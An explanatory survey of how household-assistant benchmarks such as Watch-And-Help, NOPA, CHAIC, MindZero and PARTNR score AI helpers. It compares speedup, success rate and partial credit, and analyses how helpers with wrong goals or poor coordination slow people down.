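The same benchmark uses a different rate for training than for scoring. To train the part of the learned helper that chooses subgoals, Puig and colleagues gave it 2 points whenever either agent satisfied a goal condition and took off 0.1 for each step. Each placement is therefore worth 20 steps, and the six placements of the table for two are worth 120, with no bonus for completing the set. In the online version of the benchmark, Puig and colleagues define the helper's reward as a point for reaching the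 goal minus a cost for each of the helper's own actions, which can vary by action.

In *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a helper assists simulated people with disabilities in a virtual home. Its reward adds two terms, one for achieving the person's goals and one for how the helper's action makes the person feel. Cao and colleagues included the second term because a helper that takes over the whole task can make people feel less capable, and a reward for finished goals alone does nothing to discourage this. The designers choose the weight of the second term, and the right value is as hard to determine as the right penalty for a failure in *Watch-And-Help*.

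### Two helpers over ten evenings

The choice of score can decide which helper ranks higher. Suppose a person needs 100 steps to set the table alone, and she sets it on ten evenings with each of two helpers. With helper A, the table is always ready after 80 steps. With helper B, it is ready after 50 steps on nine evenings, but on the tenth it isn't ready by step 250.

| Score over the ten evenings | Helper A | Helper B |
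|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 90% |
| Mean speedup, failure left out | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean speedup, failure entered as 250 steps | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Total steps, failure entered as 250 steps | 800 | 700 |
| Steps per success | 80 | 78 |
| Mean cumulative reward | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Helper A has the better success rate and cumulative reward, and B is better on the other measures. Mean speedup makes B look more than three times as good as A, partly because very quick episodes count for so much in the average. Speedup has this problem even when every task finishes. But B is also ahead on total steps, which isn't affected by it.

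The steps-per-success figure is a recent way of combining failures with speed. *RePace (2026)*, a method for speeding up robots that learn from demonstrations, uses it to compare robots that work alone. The calculation adds up the steps of all successful attempts, counts every failure as the full step limit even if it ended early, and divides the total by the number of successes. For B that is 450 plus 250, divided by nine. The result is roughly how many steps a robot would need to succeed once if it retried after every failure. This suits tasks that can be retried, such as picking up a cup the robot has dropped, better than tasks with a deadline, such as setting a table before guests arrive.

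The ranking depends on how many steps B's one failed evening counts as. B's nine successful evenings take 450 steps and A's ten take 800, so B is better if the failure counts as fewer than 350 steps and worse if it counts as more. Cumulative reward counts it as 500 steps, which puts A ahead, while the total in the table counts it as 250, which puts B ahead. If Puig and colleagues had awarded 0.4 points for reaching the goal instead of 1, the failure would have counted as 350 steps and the two helpers would have tied.

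Under the actual formula, B could also catch up with A by failing on only one evening in 15. That may still be too often for the dinner party, while failing one evening in ten may be acceptable for the dishwasher, which the person can finish loading in the morning. A single constant can't be right for both, which is a reason to publish the success rate and episode lengths alongside the reward, so that readers can decide for themselves how much a failure should count.

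### Faster on average, finished less often

*Watch-And-Help* reports a case in which the success rate was lower with a helper even though the mean speedup was positive. In the second test set, whose goals combine two activities, the simulated partner working alone finished 95.4% of episodes within the step limit. With a planner, the best helper that had to infer the goal, the pair finished 88.6%, and the mean speedup was 0.21.

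If Puig and colleagues ran each of the 100 tasks five times in both conditions, those rates correspond to 477 finished runs out of 500 for the partner alone and 443 with the helper. The partner would then have failed 23 times alone and 57 times with the helper, about two and a half times as often. The published standard errors are about one percentage point for the partner alone and two for the pair, so the gap of 6.8 points is roughly three times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance.

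The speedup is positive whether they left out failures or counted them as 250 steps. If they left them out, 0.21 is the average over finished episodes, and adding the failures at -1, the worst possible value, would lower it to 0.07. That is still positive, but not clearly so given a standard error of 0.04. If they counted failures as 250 steps, the finished episodes must have averaged at least 0.24. Either way, the typical finished job got faster, but more jobs went unfinished.

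The effect on cumulative reward is harder to determine because Puig and colleagues don't report it alongside these figures. By the exchange rate above, losing 6.8 points of success lowers the reward as much as adding 17 steps to the average episode. If every task took 100 steps alone, a speedup of 0.21 would save about 17 steps, so the reward would hardly change. At 150 steps alone, it would save 26, and the reward would rise. Jobs with two activities probably take more than 100 steps on average, since some solo runs reach the limit. So the helper may well have raised the cumulative reward while leaving more of the partner's jobs unfinished. This is a rough estimate, as a mean speedup can overstate the time saved.

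The two success rates also don't show which runs failed. The helper could have rescued none of the 23 runs that failed alone and spoiled 34 others, or rescued all 23 and spoiled 57, or anything in between. A helper that rescued all 23 would be much more erratic, but it might be very valuable to someone who often can't finish alone. With matched runs, a researcher could count the rescued and spoiled runs.

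Some failures also depend on how the partner responds to the helper. When Puig and colleagues paired real people with a helper that had a randomly chosen goal, the people finished more often than the simulated partner did with the same helper. The people noticed the conflict and did other parts of the job first, while the simulated partner kept competing for the same objects until time ran out. A success rate measured in simulation may therefore make a helper with the wrong goal look worse than it would be with a real person, at least on tasks where people can work around the conflict.

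Success can also rise while speed falls. *HELP (2026)*, a method for improving robots through repeated rounds of data collection and training, at first raised the success rate largely by having the robots correct their mistakes, which made them slower. Speed and success improved together only in a later round. Measuring speed alone would have missed the first round's gain in success and shown only the slowdown.

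### Credit for part of the job

Success in *Watch-And-Help* is all or nothing. A partly set table with two plates, two forks and one glass at step 250 gets the same -1 as an empty one. Several benchmarks give partial credit. CHAIC, for example, scores the share of objects delivered.

Partial credit can change which of the two helpers scores higher. If B got five of the six placements right on its failed evening, the average share of placements achieved is 98% for B and 100% for A. Using this share instead of the success rate in the reward formula gives B 0.70 and A 0.68, so B now wins. Four correct placements would also be enough. Giving credit for the five placements seems fair, since the person has only one glass left to fetch.

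But a share counts every item equally. In the reading activity in *Watch-And-Help*, sitting down on the sofa would count for as much as having the juice brought from the kitchen. A helper judged by the share delivered also has a reason to take the nearest objects first and leave the awkward ones, even if the person would have liked help with those. The share of wanted objects also leaves out any unwanted ones the helper brings, such as a third plate for a guest who isn't coming.

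Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Out*, also give credit for items that are still on the way. Two agents in a simulated world with realistic physics move items into a goal region. One agent can move a small item, but a large one takes both. The *task completion rate* measures the items delivered, and the *normalised final distance* measures how far the items have got towards the goal region. Higher is better for both.

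The two measures don't always agree. In one test, Kang and colleagues paired agents with others trained on the same human demonstrations. An agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) had a completion rate of 0.19, compared with 0.21 and 0.24 for two simple agents that imitated the demonstrations. Yet it brought the items closest to their target, with a distance score of 0.32 compared with 0.30 for each of the others. The gaps are small, but anyone choosing between these agents would have to decide how much credit, if any, to give for moving a sofa close to the truck without loading it.

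Completion rate and distance score ranked two other agents in the same order when 32 people played with them. One agent used a standard imitation method. The other added varied partner behaviour to its training data and predicted the results of several possible actions before choosing one. The standard agent scored 0.39 on completion and 0.55 on distance, and the other scored 0.65 and 0.71. The gap is smaller on distance because items the standard agent moved only part of the way still earn credit.

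Another reason the completion rate is the better evidence here is that the second agent chooses the action it predicts will do best on the distance score, so part of its lead on that score is built in. It still delivered far more items, even though it wasn't optimising deliveries directly. But the comparison is between two helpers, so it doesn't show how many of the smaller items the people would have delivered alone.

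Scoring by distance can also mislead. A sofa wedged in the front doorway, a metre from the truck, scores well, but it may be more trouble to the person than one still in the living room.

Another approach is to report partial credit separately from success. Next to the success rate, *HELP* includes *failure progress*, the proportion of the task that a robot completed before it failed. This avoids mixing finished and unfinished jobs in one number, but each robot's failure progress is an average over only its own failures. If a good robot fails only when a fridge door is stuck at the start, and a poor one often drops the milk at the last moment, the good robot will have the lower failure progress.

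If a job is left unfinished, the person would probably want to know how much work remains for her. In a simulator, a researcher could measure this directly by switching the helper off at step 250 and letting the simulated partner carry on alone. One missing glass might take 10 more steps. If the helper has put the plates in cupboards where the partner doesn't expect them, the rest of the job might take 150 steps, more than the partner needed to do the whole task alone from the start. Partial credit can't show that the helper has left her worse off, because the share delivered is zero whether the plates are in the wrong cupboards or still where they began.

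## How can a helper slow a task down?

A helper that puts plates in the wrong cupboard adds work. Most helpers also save some work, so the speedup is negative only if the helper adds more steps than it saves. A helper can add steps in several ways, sometimes even when it is right about the goal. In the examples below, a person working alone again needs 100 steps to set the table for two.

### Undoing finished work

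Suppose a person is setting the dinner table, but the helper wrongly infers that she is clearing up. She puts a plate on the table at step 30, and by step 42 the helper has moved it to the dishwasher. She has to walk eight steps to the dishwasher, open it, take out the plate, walk back and put it down, which takes 19 steps. If that were the only delay, the table would be ready after 119 steps instead of 100, a speedup of -0.16.

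But the helper's goal hasn't changed, so it will come back for the plate. This is a *goal conflict*, in which the two goals can't both be met and each agent undoes the other's work. *Watch-And-Help* describes a case where the helper inferred that a wine glass belonged in the dishwasher, while the simulated partner wanted it on the dinner table. The two got stuck in a loop, moving the glass back and forth. The partner makes a new plan at every step from what it sees and doesn't track the helper's goal, so it keeps planning to put the glass back.

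### Competing for the same object

A helper with the right goal can still waste the person's time. Suppose the person is walking towards a fork six steps away, and the helper, which is closer, grabs it first. After four steps she sees that the fork is gone and turns back for the plates, wasting eight steps in all. The fork still reaches the table, so she is probably better off than she would have been alone, but she would have been even better off if the helper had gone for a plate.

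Competition over objects usually shrinks the benefit of help without reversing it. But it can slow the task down if the helper picks something up and fails to deliver it, because the person being helped can't use a fork that the helper is holding. One of the trained helpers in *Watch-And-Help* usually failed in this way.

The best helper in that benchmark, apart from the oracles, avoided competing with its partner. Puig and colleagues gave it the true goal and had it rule out whichever subgoal the partner was about to pursue. If she was going for a fork, the helper chose among the plates and glasses.

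### Standing in the way

The helpers in *Watch-And-Help* choose actions such as walking to the kitchen, but they don't plan the path itself. This makes the search for a plan much smaller, though it also means a helper can't predict where its partner is about to walk. Puig and colleagues report that the helper sometimes blocks its partner by accident.

Small delays can add up to more time than the helper saves. Suppose a person setting the table alone would take 100 steps and make six trips to the kitchen. The helper takes over one trip, which saves her 15 steps, but it stands in the kitchen doorway, which she goes through twice on each of the other five trips. If she loses three steps each time she goes through, she loses 30 in total, and the table is ready after 115 steps. The speedup is -0.13, even though the helper put the right object in the right place.

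Simple rules can prevent some of this. *MindZero* includes a small test world, a 10-by-10 grid in which a simulated person wants to put two particular blocks side by side. The helper must yield to her and keep out of her path. When its goal was chosen at random, its speedup was exactly 0, so it neither helped her nor slowed her down. The rules may not be the only reason, though, because the grid has eight blocks and more than half of all possible pairs include neither of the two she needs.

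### Moving things the person has already found

Suppose the person noticed two water glasses in a cabinet earlier. While she is in another room, the helper moves them to the kitchen counter, which is closer to the table. She walks ten steps to the cabinet, uses one more step to open it, and finds it empty. If she then uses eight steps on each of two wrong guesses before she sees the glasses, the helper's move has made her waste 27 steps.

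The simulated partner in *Watch-And-Help* can be slowed down in the same way. It keeps its belief about where an unseen object is until it sees something that contradicts it, so it would also walk to the empty cabinet. Freedman and colleagues give an example of a robot that delays noisy children on purpose by hiding the musical instruments and the television remote, which keeps things quiet until the children find them.

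Both agents in Online Watch-And-Help can see the whole home, so a helper can't slow the other agent down by moving things out of its sight. A helper that constantly moves things around could therefore score better there than in a home with closed cupboards.

### Leaving mistakes to correct

A mistake can cost steps even if the helper never repeats it. Say the helper puts both plates on the coffee table when the person wants them on the dinner table. The cupboard they came from was six steps from the dinner table, and the coffee table is 14 steps from it, so her round trip to fetch them is 16 steps longer. If the coffee table had been closer than the cupboard, the same mistake would have saved her steps, because speedup depends on how far the object is from where it belongs.

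A helper can also create work by accident. In another of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a robot walks around the edge of a carpet to stay out of the way of someone vacuuming, trips over the cord and pulls the plug out of the wall. The person has to stop and plug the vacuum back in. Better goal inference wouldn't have prevented this, because the robot already knew the goal and was trying to keep clear. Simulated tests include few such accidents, although fragile objects can break in three of the eight CHAIC tasks.

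### Why skill makes a wrong goal worse

The helper with a randomly chosen goal in *Watch-And-Help* was capable, since Puig and colleagues gave it the same planner as the simulated partner, but it proved counterproductive. Its goal conflicted with the partner's in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% of episodes where the partner was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. If the five activities were equally common in the test set, the conflict rate for the other three must have averaged about 23%.

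The difference may come from the lists of possible placements. All seven kinds of food and drink that can go in the fridge can also go on the dinner table for a meal, and five of them can go on the coffee table for the reading activity. Plates, forks and glasses can go only on the dinner table or in the dishwasher. A random goal therefore has more ways to clash with the partner's goal over food and drink than over tableware. Sending the same kind of object to different places doesn't always cause a clash, because goals specify kinds of objects, not particular ones. If the apartment has four plates, the helper can load two into the dishwasher while the partner sets the table with the other two.

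The helper that chose actions at random had no significant effect on the partner. An agent in this simulator has 167 possible actions at each step on average. To get a plate from the table into the dishwasher, a random helper would have to pick it up, walk to the dishwasher, open it and put the plate in, all by chance. The planner with a wrong goal carries out that sequence deliberately, and if the partner takes the plate out again, it starts over.

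A rough formula shows how skill and the goal combine. Suppose the helper completes *n* placements. A share *a* of them are ones the person wants, and each saves her *c* steps. A share *b* undo her work, and each adds *d* steps. The rest make no difference.

`steps saved = n × (a × c - b × d)`

Suppose a wanted placement saves the person 15 steps and one she has to undo adds 30. Guessing at random got about 8% of placements right in *Watch-And-Help*, so *a* is 0.08, and suppose *b*, the share she undoes, is 0.2. Each placement then adds 4.8 steps to her task on average. A skilled helper that completes three placements per episode adds about 14 steps, while a random one that completes one every five episodes adds about one step per episode.

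Now suppose the helper infers the goal with a precision of 0.85, as Puig and colleagues' model did on the first test set, and only 5% of its placements undo her work. Each placement then saves her about 11 steps. The skilled helper saves her about 34 steps in total, and the random one saves her almost nothing because it still completes so few placements.

Whether a helper's total effect is positive or negative depends on its goal, and greater skill makes that effect larger. Making a helper faster or more reliable at carrying things is therefore an improvement only if its goal is usually right. The harm from bad goal inference could also be easy to miss in a clumsy prototype and become obvious once the hardware improves.

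### Losses in CHAIC

CHAIC reports results for a wide range of helpers. Its efficiency improvement is negative when the helper and the simulated person together deliver fewer objects than the person does alone.

Du and colleagues tested seven helpers. One picks at random from a list of sensible plans, such as fetching a particular object. Another follows hand-written rules, and a third is the oracle. Two use large models, one GPT-4o with camera images and the other GPT-4 with a separate model that recognises the person's actions. The last two learned by trial and error, one of them with the method from *Smart Help*. The table gives the efficiency improvement for each helper and the share of objects the person delivers alone.

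| Task | Alone | Random plan | Rules | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Oracle | Trial and error | Smart Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.53 | -0.02 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.31 | -0.19 | -0.12 |
| High objects | 0.30 | -0.05 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.37 | -0.16 | -0.17 |
| High containers | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.47 | -0.25 | -0.28 |
| High destination | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 | -0.20 | 0.23 | 0.56 | -0.22 | 0.01 |
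| Low objects | 0.51 | -0.01 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.38 | -0.16 | -0.04 |
| Obstacles | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Shopping | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.39 | -0.13 | -0.13 |
| Moving furniture | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Fifteen of the 56 scores are negative, and 11 of those belong to the two helpers that learned by trial and error. No helper has a negative score on the tasks with obstacles or furniture, where the person achieves so little alone that a helper can hardly make the result worse.

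Du and colleagues describe the two learned helpers as performing about the same as no helper in most tasks, which seems a little generous. On the task with high containers, the person and helper together delivered 28% of the objects with one learned helper and 26% with the other, compared with 38% for the person alone in the same set of tests. The standard error of the solo figure is about three percentage points. Even if the helped runs varied as much, both drops would be more than twice the standard error of the difference.

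A helper that knows what the person is doing can still fail to be useful if it hasn't learned how to help. The *Smart Help* version received the person's true actions, and its model of her predicted her current goal with 93% accuracy. But because the simulator is slow, it and the other learned helper had only 10,000 steps of practice on each task.

GPT-4o's one negative score is weaker evidence. On the task with a high destination, the pair delivered 26% of the objects and the person alone delivered 28%, but the gap is much smaller than the standard error of five points on each figure. Du and colleagues explain that this helper often couldn't tell what the person wanted, so it kept following her, delivered nothing and sometimes blocked her path. Delivering nothing doesn't fit this task well, because the helper made 18% of the pair's deliveries. The person therefore delivered about 21% of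 the objects herself, down from 28% alone. If the loss is real, the blocked path is the more likely cause. The tests date from mid-2024, so newer models might do better.

Helpers in CHAIC often carried the wrong objects without doing harm. On the task without constraints, only 15% of the objects the rule-based helper delivered were wanted, yet its efficiency improvement was 0.15. Each episode has a single destination, so a helper that delivers an unwanted loaf of bread wastes its own time but doesn't delay the person or undo her work. In the formula above, *b* is close to zero, so even random plans score near zero on most tasks. A benchmark like this is therefore a less strict test of goal inference than *Watch-And-Help*, where objects can have conflicting destinations.

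### Acting when help is likely to be worth it

A helper that isn't sure of the goal could act on its best guess or wait. Puig and colleagues built the planner in *NOPA* to choose between these at every step. It keeps up to 20 guesses at the goal at once to estimate its uncertainty.

A neural network proposes the guesses after comparing the current state of the apartment with its state at the start. For each guess, a planner forecasts the partner's next 15 steps. If the partner does something that isn't in the forecast, the helper drops that guess. When no guesses are left or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 new guesses.

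The network was trained on episodes in which the partner worked alone, so it may treat changes the helper makes to the apartment as the partner's. If the helper puts a plate on the coffee table by mistake, the network could infer that the partner wants plates there. Checking the network's guesses against the partner's own actions should catch many such errors.

The planner then gives a value to each thing the helper could bring about, such as a plate being on the dinner table. With the weights that Puig and colleagues used, the value is:

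`V = p × max(L_partner - L_helper, 0) - L_helper - 5 × D`

Here *p* is the helper's estimate of the probability that this step is needed, calculated as the share of the guesses in which it is needed. *L_partner* is the number of steps before the partner would get it done, and *L_helper* is the number the helper would need. The first term is the expected number of steps saved, and the second is the helper's effort. The third is a penalty for disturbing the home, where *D* is the added difference from its starting state. The penalty becomes a bonus when the helper puts back an object that nobody needs.

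Suppose the person is holding two forks, and the helper's guesses are evenly split between the dinner table and the coffee table. In the table below, each moved object counts as one unit of disturbance.

| Option | p | Partner's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand her a plate | 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Put a plate on the dinner table | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | -5 |
| Hand her a fork she is about to grab | 1 | 4 | 3 | -7 |
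| Stand still | - | - | - | 0 |

Handing over the plate has the highest value because she will need one whichever table she has in mind. Handing over the fork has a low value because she would have it almost as soon without help, so the formula also discourages the helper from competing with her.

The planner also considers keeping things as they were at the start, which has a value of 0 because it takes no steps and disturbs nothing. The helper therefore moves only if another option is worth more than 0. Even when the helper is certain that an object is needed, it acts only if the number of steps the partner would take is more than twice its own plus five.

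The planner acts on much less certain guesses about placements further ahead. If none of the 15-step forecasts reaches a placement but some of the guessed goals include it, the planner assumes the partner would need 100 steps. If the helper could do it in 20, the value is 80*p* - 25, which is positive when *p* exceeds 31%. The formula also doesn't count the steps the partner would lose if the guess were wrong, except through the disturbance penalty. A more careful version would subtract the steps needed to carry the plate back from the wrong table, multiplied by the chance that it is the wrong table.

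*NOPA*, which keeps several guesses about the goal, had a higher speedup than every other helper tested except the oracle. A helper that used the same network but acted only on the most probable goal did worse. The difference was larger when the network had trained on 300 episodes instead of 6,000, so keeping several guesses helped more when the guesses were worse.

Another helper ignored its partner's actions. It sampled goals at random and pursued the subgoal most common among them. This strategy is cautious, since a subgoal that serves many goals is unlikely to be wrong, but its speedup was low. Removing parts of *NOPA* also lowered its score. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made goal inference much worse, and without the check against the partner's actions, the helper took much longer to become accurate. Letting it leave unneeded objects out barely changed its speedup.

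### MindZero on the same benchmark

In 2026, *MindZero* reported new results on Online Watch-And-Help. It keeps *NOPA*'s planner but replaces the goal inference with a language model that lists possible goals and gives each a probability. Training needs no examples labelled with the true goal. The model gets a higher reward for goals that make sense in a home and would explain what the person has done so far, plus a bonus for spreading probability across the goals.

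The bonus stops the model from committing too early. Suppose a person has picked up two forks, which fits a table for two and a table for three equally well. The bonus is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one goal and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly, and the rest of the reward is the same either way. If one goal fits three times as well as the other, the reward is highest at 75% and 25%. The model therefore does best when its probabilities match the evidence, which is necessary for a planner that weighs goals by their probability.

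The table shows the mean speedup for helpers whose goal inferences come from different sources, and roughly how long a 100-step task would take at each speedup.

| Source of the goal | Speedup | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | -0.022 | 102 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model, before training | 0.023 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.094 | 91 |
| Qwen3-235B, a large model | 0.123 | 89 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.177 | 85 |
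| Qwen3-4B after *MindZero* training | 0.191 | 84 |
| The same, with only one goal at a time | 0.103 | 91 |
| The same, without the bonus | 0.052 | 95 |

The trained small model slightly outperformed the best large one, which had no time to reason before answering because a helper has to act in real time. Without the bonus for spreading its probabilities, the trained model lost almost three quarters of its speedup, and with only one goal at a time it lost nearly half. So most of the improvement depends on the helper not committing to a single goal too soon. The training doesn't work for every model. A smaller one, Llama-3.2-3B, reached only 0.043. *MindZero* attributes this to poor examples the model had learned from while practising the answer format.

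These figures are far below the 1.29 that the oracle reached in 2023, but they aren't comparable with it because the agents in the 2026 version see only part of the home, so both have to search. The harm from a random goal is also small here, at about two extra steps per hundred on average. That average could come from many harmless episodes and a few very bad ones.

A helper can also fail if its guesses change too often. In *MindZero*'s grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both had a speedup of 0 because the helper kept changing direction and hadn't picked up a block by the time the task ended.

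### The price of caution

A helper can reduce the risk of acting on a wrong guess by waiting for more evidence, but waiting has drawbacks, which Freedman and colleagues measured in a simulated kitchen. A robot helps a human make oatmeal, cereal or waffles, all equally likely, and can either start at once or watch the human briefly first. The robot's controller, Riker, lets the researcher set the highest acceptable probability that the team fails. Freedman and colleagues ran 2,100 simulations, 50 for each level of risk.

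When Riker tolerated less risk, expected relative helpfulness was lower, and it dropped sharply near a risk limit of 0.5. The drop is probably abrupt because the plan gives the robot only two choices of when to start. Lower risk limits also made failures less common, because the robot was less likely to guess the wrong breakfast and start too soon. A very cautious robot does nothing unless it is sure it can help, so the human works almost alone and helpfulness approaches zero.

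The simulations may make risky help look better than it is. A run ended as soon as the team failed, and the researchers calculated helpfulness only up to that point. In a real kitchen the person would have to put away the waffle iron and start again, and those extra steps would lower the robot's helpfulness. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that failed runs could have scored lower on helpfulness if they had continued.

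When we count the steps the person spends recovering from the helper's mistakes, waiting helps up to a point and then hurts. Suppose the helper commits to a goal at some step while the person sets the table, and a wrong goal always adds 70 steps to her task. The longer the helper waits, the more likely it is to choose the right goal, but the less work is left for it to help with. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern.

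| Step at which the helper commits | Chance of being right | Steps saved if right | Average steps saved | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 38 | -27 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 75% | 30 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 95% | 22 | 17 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0.05 |

A helper that commits at step 10 and one that commits at step 50 both save five steps on average. The first commits too early and the second too late, so a designer can't learn from the average alone whether a helper should wait longer or act sooner.

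Mean speedup is even less informative here, because it gives more weight to quick episodes. The helper that commits at step 2 has a mean speedup of 0, the same as one that never moves, although it adds 27 steps to the person's task on an average evening. It slows the person down on six evenings out of ten, but the large speedups on the other four cancel this out. A published speedup close to zero, like those of the untrained models on Online Watch-And-Help, could come from a helper that does very little or from one that does a lot of good and a lot of harm.

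A researcher could usually tell a bold helper from a cautious one by the share of episodes with a negative speedup and the step at which the helper first moved an object. The bold helper has more negative episodes and moves its first object earlier. A researcher could also repeat the test at several levels of caution, as Freedman and colleagues did, but let each run continue after a wrong guess until the table is set.

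## Do real people finish sooner with a helper?

Most of the results so far come from simulated partners, but several research groups have had real people control the character being helped. In *Habitat 3.0*, people needed 19% to 25% fewer steps with a robot than alone, but in *PARTNR* they needed 13% to 40% more. Two older studies, *Watch-And-Help* and *NOPA*, provide less evidence about speed and more about how people deal with a helper that has the wrong goal.

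### Twelve people and three helpers

For *Watch-And-Help*, Puig and colleagues recruited 12 people and ran 90 trials on the 30 tasks that six other people had already done alone. Each person worked with each of three helpers at least twice. Ninety trials are just enough to test each task with each helper once.

The *planner helper* inferred the goal from a demonstration and planned its actions the way the simulated partner does. The *hybrid helper* had the same inferred goal, but a trained model chose its subgoals. The *random-goal helper* was as skilled as the planner helper, but its goal was drawn at random. On each task, Puig and colleagues gave it the same random goal with people as with the simulated partner, so a lucky draw couldn't favour either.

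After each trial, the person rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about her goal, how helpful it was, and whether she would trust it to do its job. On the helpfulness scale, 1 meant the helper hurt and 4 was neutral, so a rating below 4 meant she thought the helper had hurt, much as a harmful helper gets a speedup below zero.

The three helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated partner, and the ratings were consistent with the scores. The participants knew the exact goal, so they could easily spot a fork being taken to the wrong place. It would be harder to judge a helper that saved only a few steps, because nobody did the same task both with and without help.

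### Working around the wrong goal

The random-goal helper was the only one whose results differed significantly between real people and the simulated partner. Its cumulative reward was higher with people (t(29) = -2.36, p = 0.03) because they finished within the 250 steps more often.

In one trial, the helper tried to move a wine glass from the dinner table to the dishwasher, a conflict that trapped the simulated partner in a loop. The person working with the helper left the glass until she had put everything else on the table, then went back for it.

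This worked partly because the benchmark ends an episode as soon as the goal is reached, so the glass had to be on the table for only one step. The helper still had the wrong goal, so in a real home it would probably take the glass away during dinner.

People don't seem to have finished any faster with the random-goal helper either. It was counterproductive for the simulated partner, and Puig and colleagues found no significant difference in speedup between helping people and helping the simulated partner. Postponing the disputed glass kept the person out of an endless loop, but she may still have lost time to the helper.

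### What small samples can show

For the other two helpers, reward did not differ significantly between people and the simulated partner (t(29) = -1.78, p = 0.1 for the planner helper and t(29) = -0.5, p = 0.62 for the hybrid). If Puig and colleagues subtracted the rewards in the same order each time, all three helpers scored higher with people. So real people may be somewhat easier to help than the simulated partner, at least when success counts as much as it does in cumulative reward.

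The human trial in *NOPA* was smaller. Puig and colleagues recruited 10 people who had never used the system and ran 40 trials on 10 test episodes. In each trial, a person either worked alone or had one of three helpers. *NOPA* weighs several guesses about the person's goal, the second helper acted only on the most probable goal, and the third had a random goal. The participants weren't told which helper they had.

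The helpers again ranked in the same order with people as with the simulated partner. *NOPA*'s performance with people did not differ significantly from its performance with the simulated partner (t(9) = 0.87, p = 0.40).

That doesn't mean the two were equal. With ten pairs of results, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences. With the 30 pairs in *Watch-And-Help*, the average would still have to be about half that standard deviation. The difference in the *NOPA* trial was 0.87 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about -1.4 to 3.1, so the true difference could be more than three times as large or go in the opposite direction.

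The matching rankings are encouraging but not very strong evidence. Three helpers can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The actual chance of a coincidental match is higher, because the random-goal helper was always likely to come last. That leaves one uncertain comparison in each study, and both comparisons would match by luck one time in four.

A single clear trial is enough to show that people can work around a goal conflict. Samples of this size can also detect large effects, but they can't establish that a helper with a speedup of 0.05 is useful. Neither published test measures whether people finished sooner with a helper than alone, because both compare real people with the simulated partner.

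### Slower with a language model

*PARTNR* is a much larger study, with 129 non-expert participants. They used a keyboard and mouse to control a character in a simulated home, on tasks given in everyday language. In one task, the candles have to come off the dining table before the plates go on it. Tasks have 4.7 conditions to satisfy on average.

There were four setups: one person working alone, two people working together with one controlling the robot, and one person working with a robot controlled by either of two language models. The *large-model robot* used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The *small-model robot* used the 8-billion version, which *PARTNR* trained further on the larger model's successful plans.

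| | One person | Two people | Person and large-model robot | Person and small-model robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3,047 | 2,370 | 4,268 | 3,443 |
| Speedup | 0 | 0.29 | -0.29 | -0.12 |
| Success rate | 93% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Subtasks done by the robot | - | 59% | 16% | 26% |
| Extraneous effort | 9% | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Steps before the first pickup | 2,459 | 1,762 | 2,624 | 2,165 |

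The speedups come from the average step counts. A step in this simulator is much shorter than in *Watch-And-Help*, so only the ratios are comparable. The headline result, that people took 1.1 times as many steps with a robot as alone, is for the small-model robot. With the large-model robot, they took 1.4 times as many. A second person gave a speedup of 0.29, slightly less than the speedup calculated from the rounded headline ratios.

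The direction of the effect is clear. If the published margins are standard errors, the gap between working alone and working with a robot is nearly four times its standard error for the small-model robot and more than ten times for the large-model robot.

With real people, the success rates barely changed. When a language model also played the person, the same kinds of robots had success rates of only 73% and 70%. *PARTNR* explains that real people adapt to a model's mistakes, which a simulated person can't recover from. Reporting only success with real people would therefore have missed most of the harm, because people made up for the robots' mistakes by taking longer.

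### Work taken over and work wasted

*Task offloading* is the share of subtasks the robot did. The small-model robot did 26% of them, which *PARTNR* counts as evidence that it can still be useful. But at her solo pace, the person would have finished the remaining 74% in about 2,255 steps, and the pair took 3,443. She must have worked more slowly on her own share, waited for the robot, or had to find or fix things because of it. The offloading figure doesn't distinguish between these causes.

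*Extraneous effort* is the share of successful actions that did not bring the task closer to completion, such as moving an object nobody needs or redoing a finished subtask. It was lowest for one person working alone and highest for two people, who were the fastest. So a team can duplicate a moderate amount of work and still get a good speedup, and wasted actions are unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

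Two people picked up their first object 697 steps earlier than one person alone and finished 677 steps earlier, which suggests that nearly all of their advantage came from finding something sooner. With the small-model robot, the first pickup came 294 steps earlier than for one person alone, but the task finished 396 steps later, which suggests that the slowdown came after the pair had started moving things.

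This subtraction is rough, since the two averages may not cover exactly the same episodes. For one person alone, four fifths of the steps came before the first pickup, which seems like a lot for a task with several objects to move.

### Poor coordination or slow decisions?

*PARTNR* attributes this to poor coordination by language models. Two people can divide a job between them, while the models lose track of what their partner is doing. Tests without real people support this explanation. One model-controlled agent needed 2,519 steps, two agents with separate models needed 3,295, and two agents controlled by a single model needed 2,298. The second agent therefore saved steps when one model kept track of both. Extraneous effort was about four times as high with two separate models as with a single agent.

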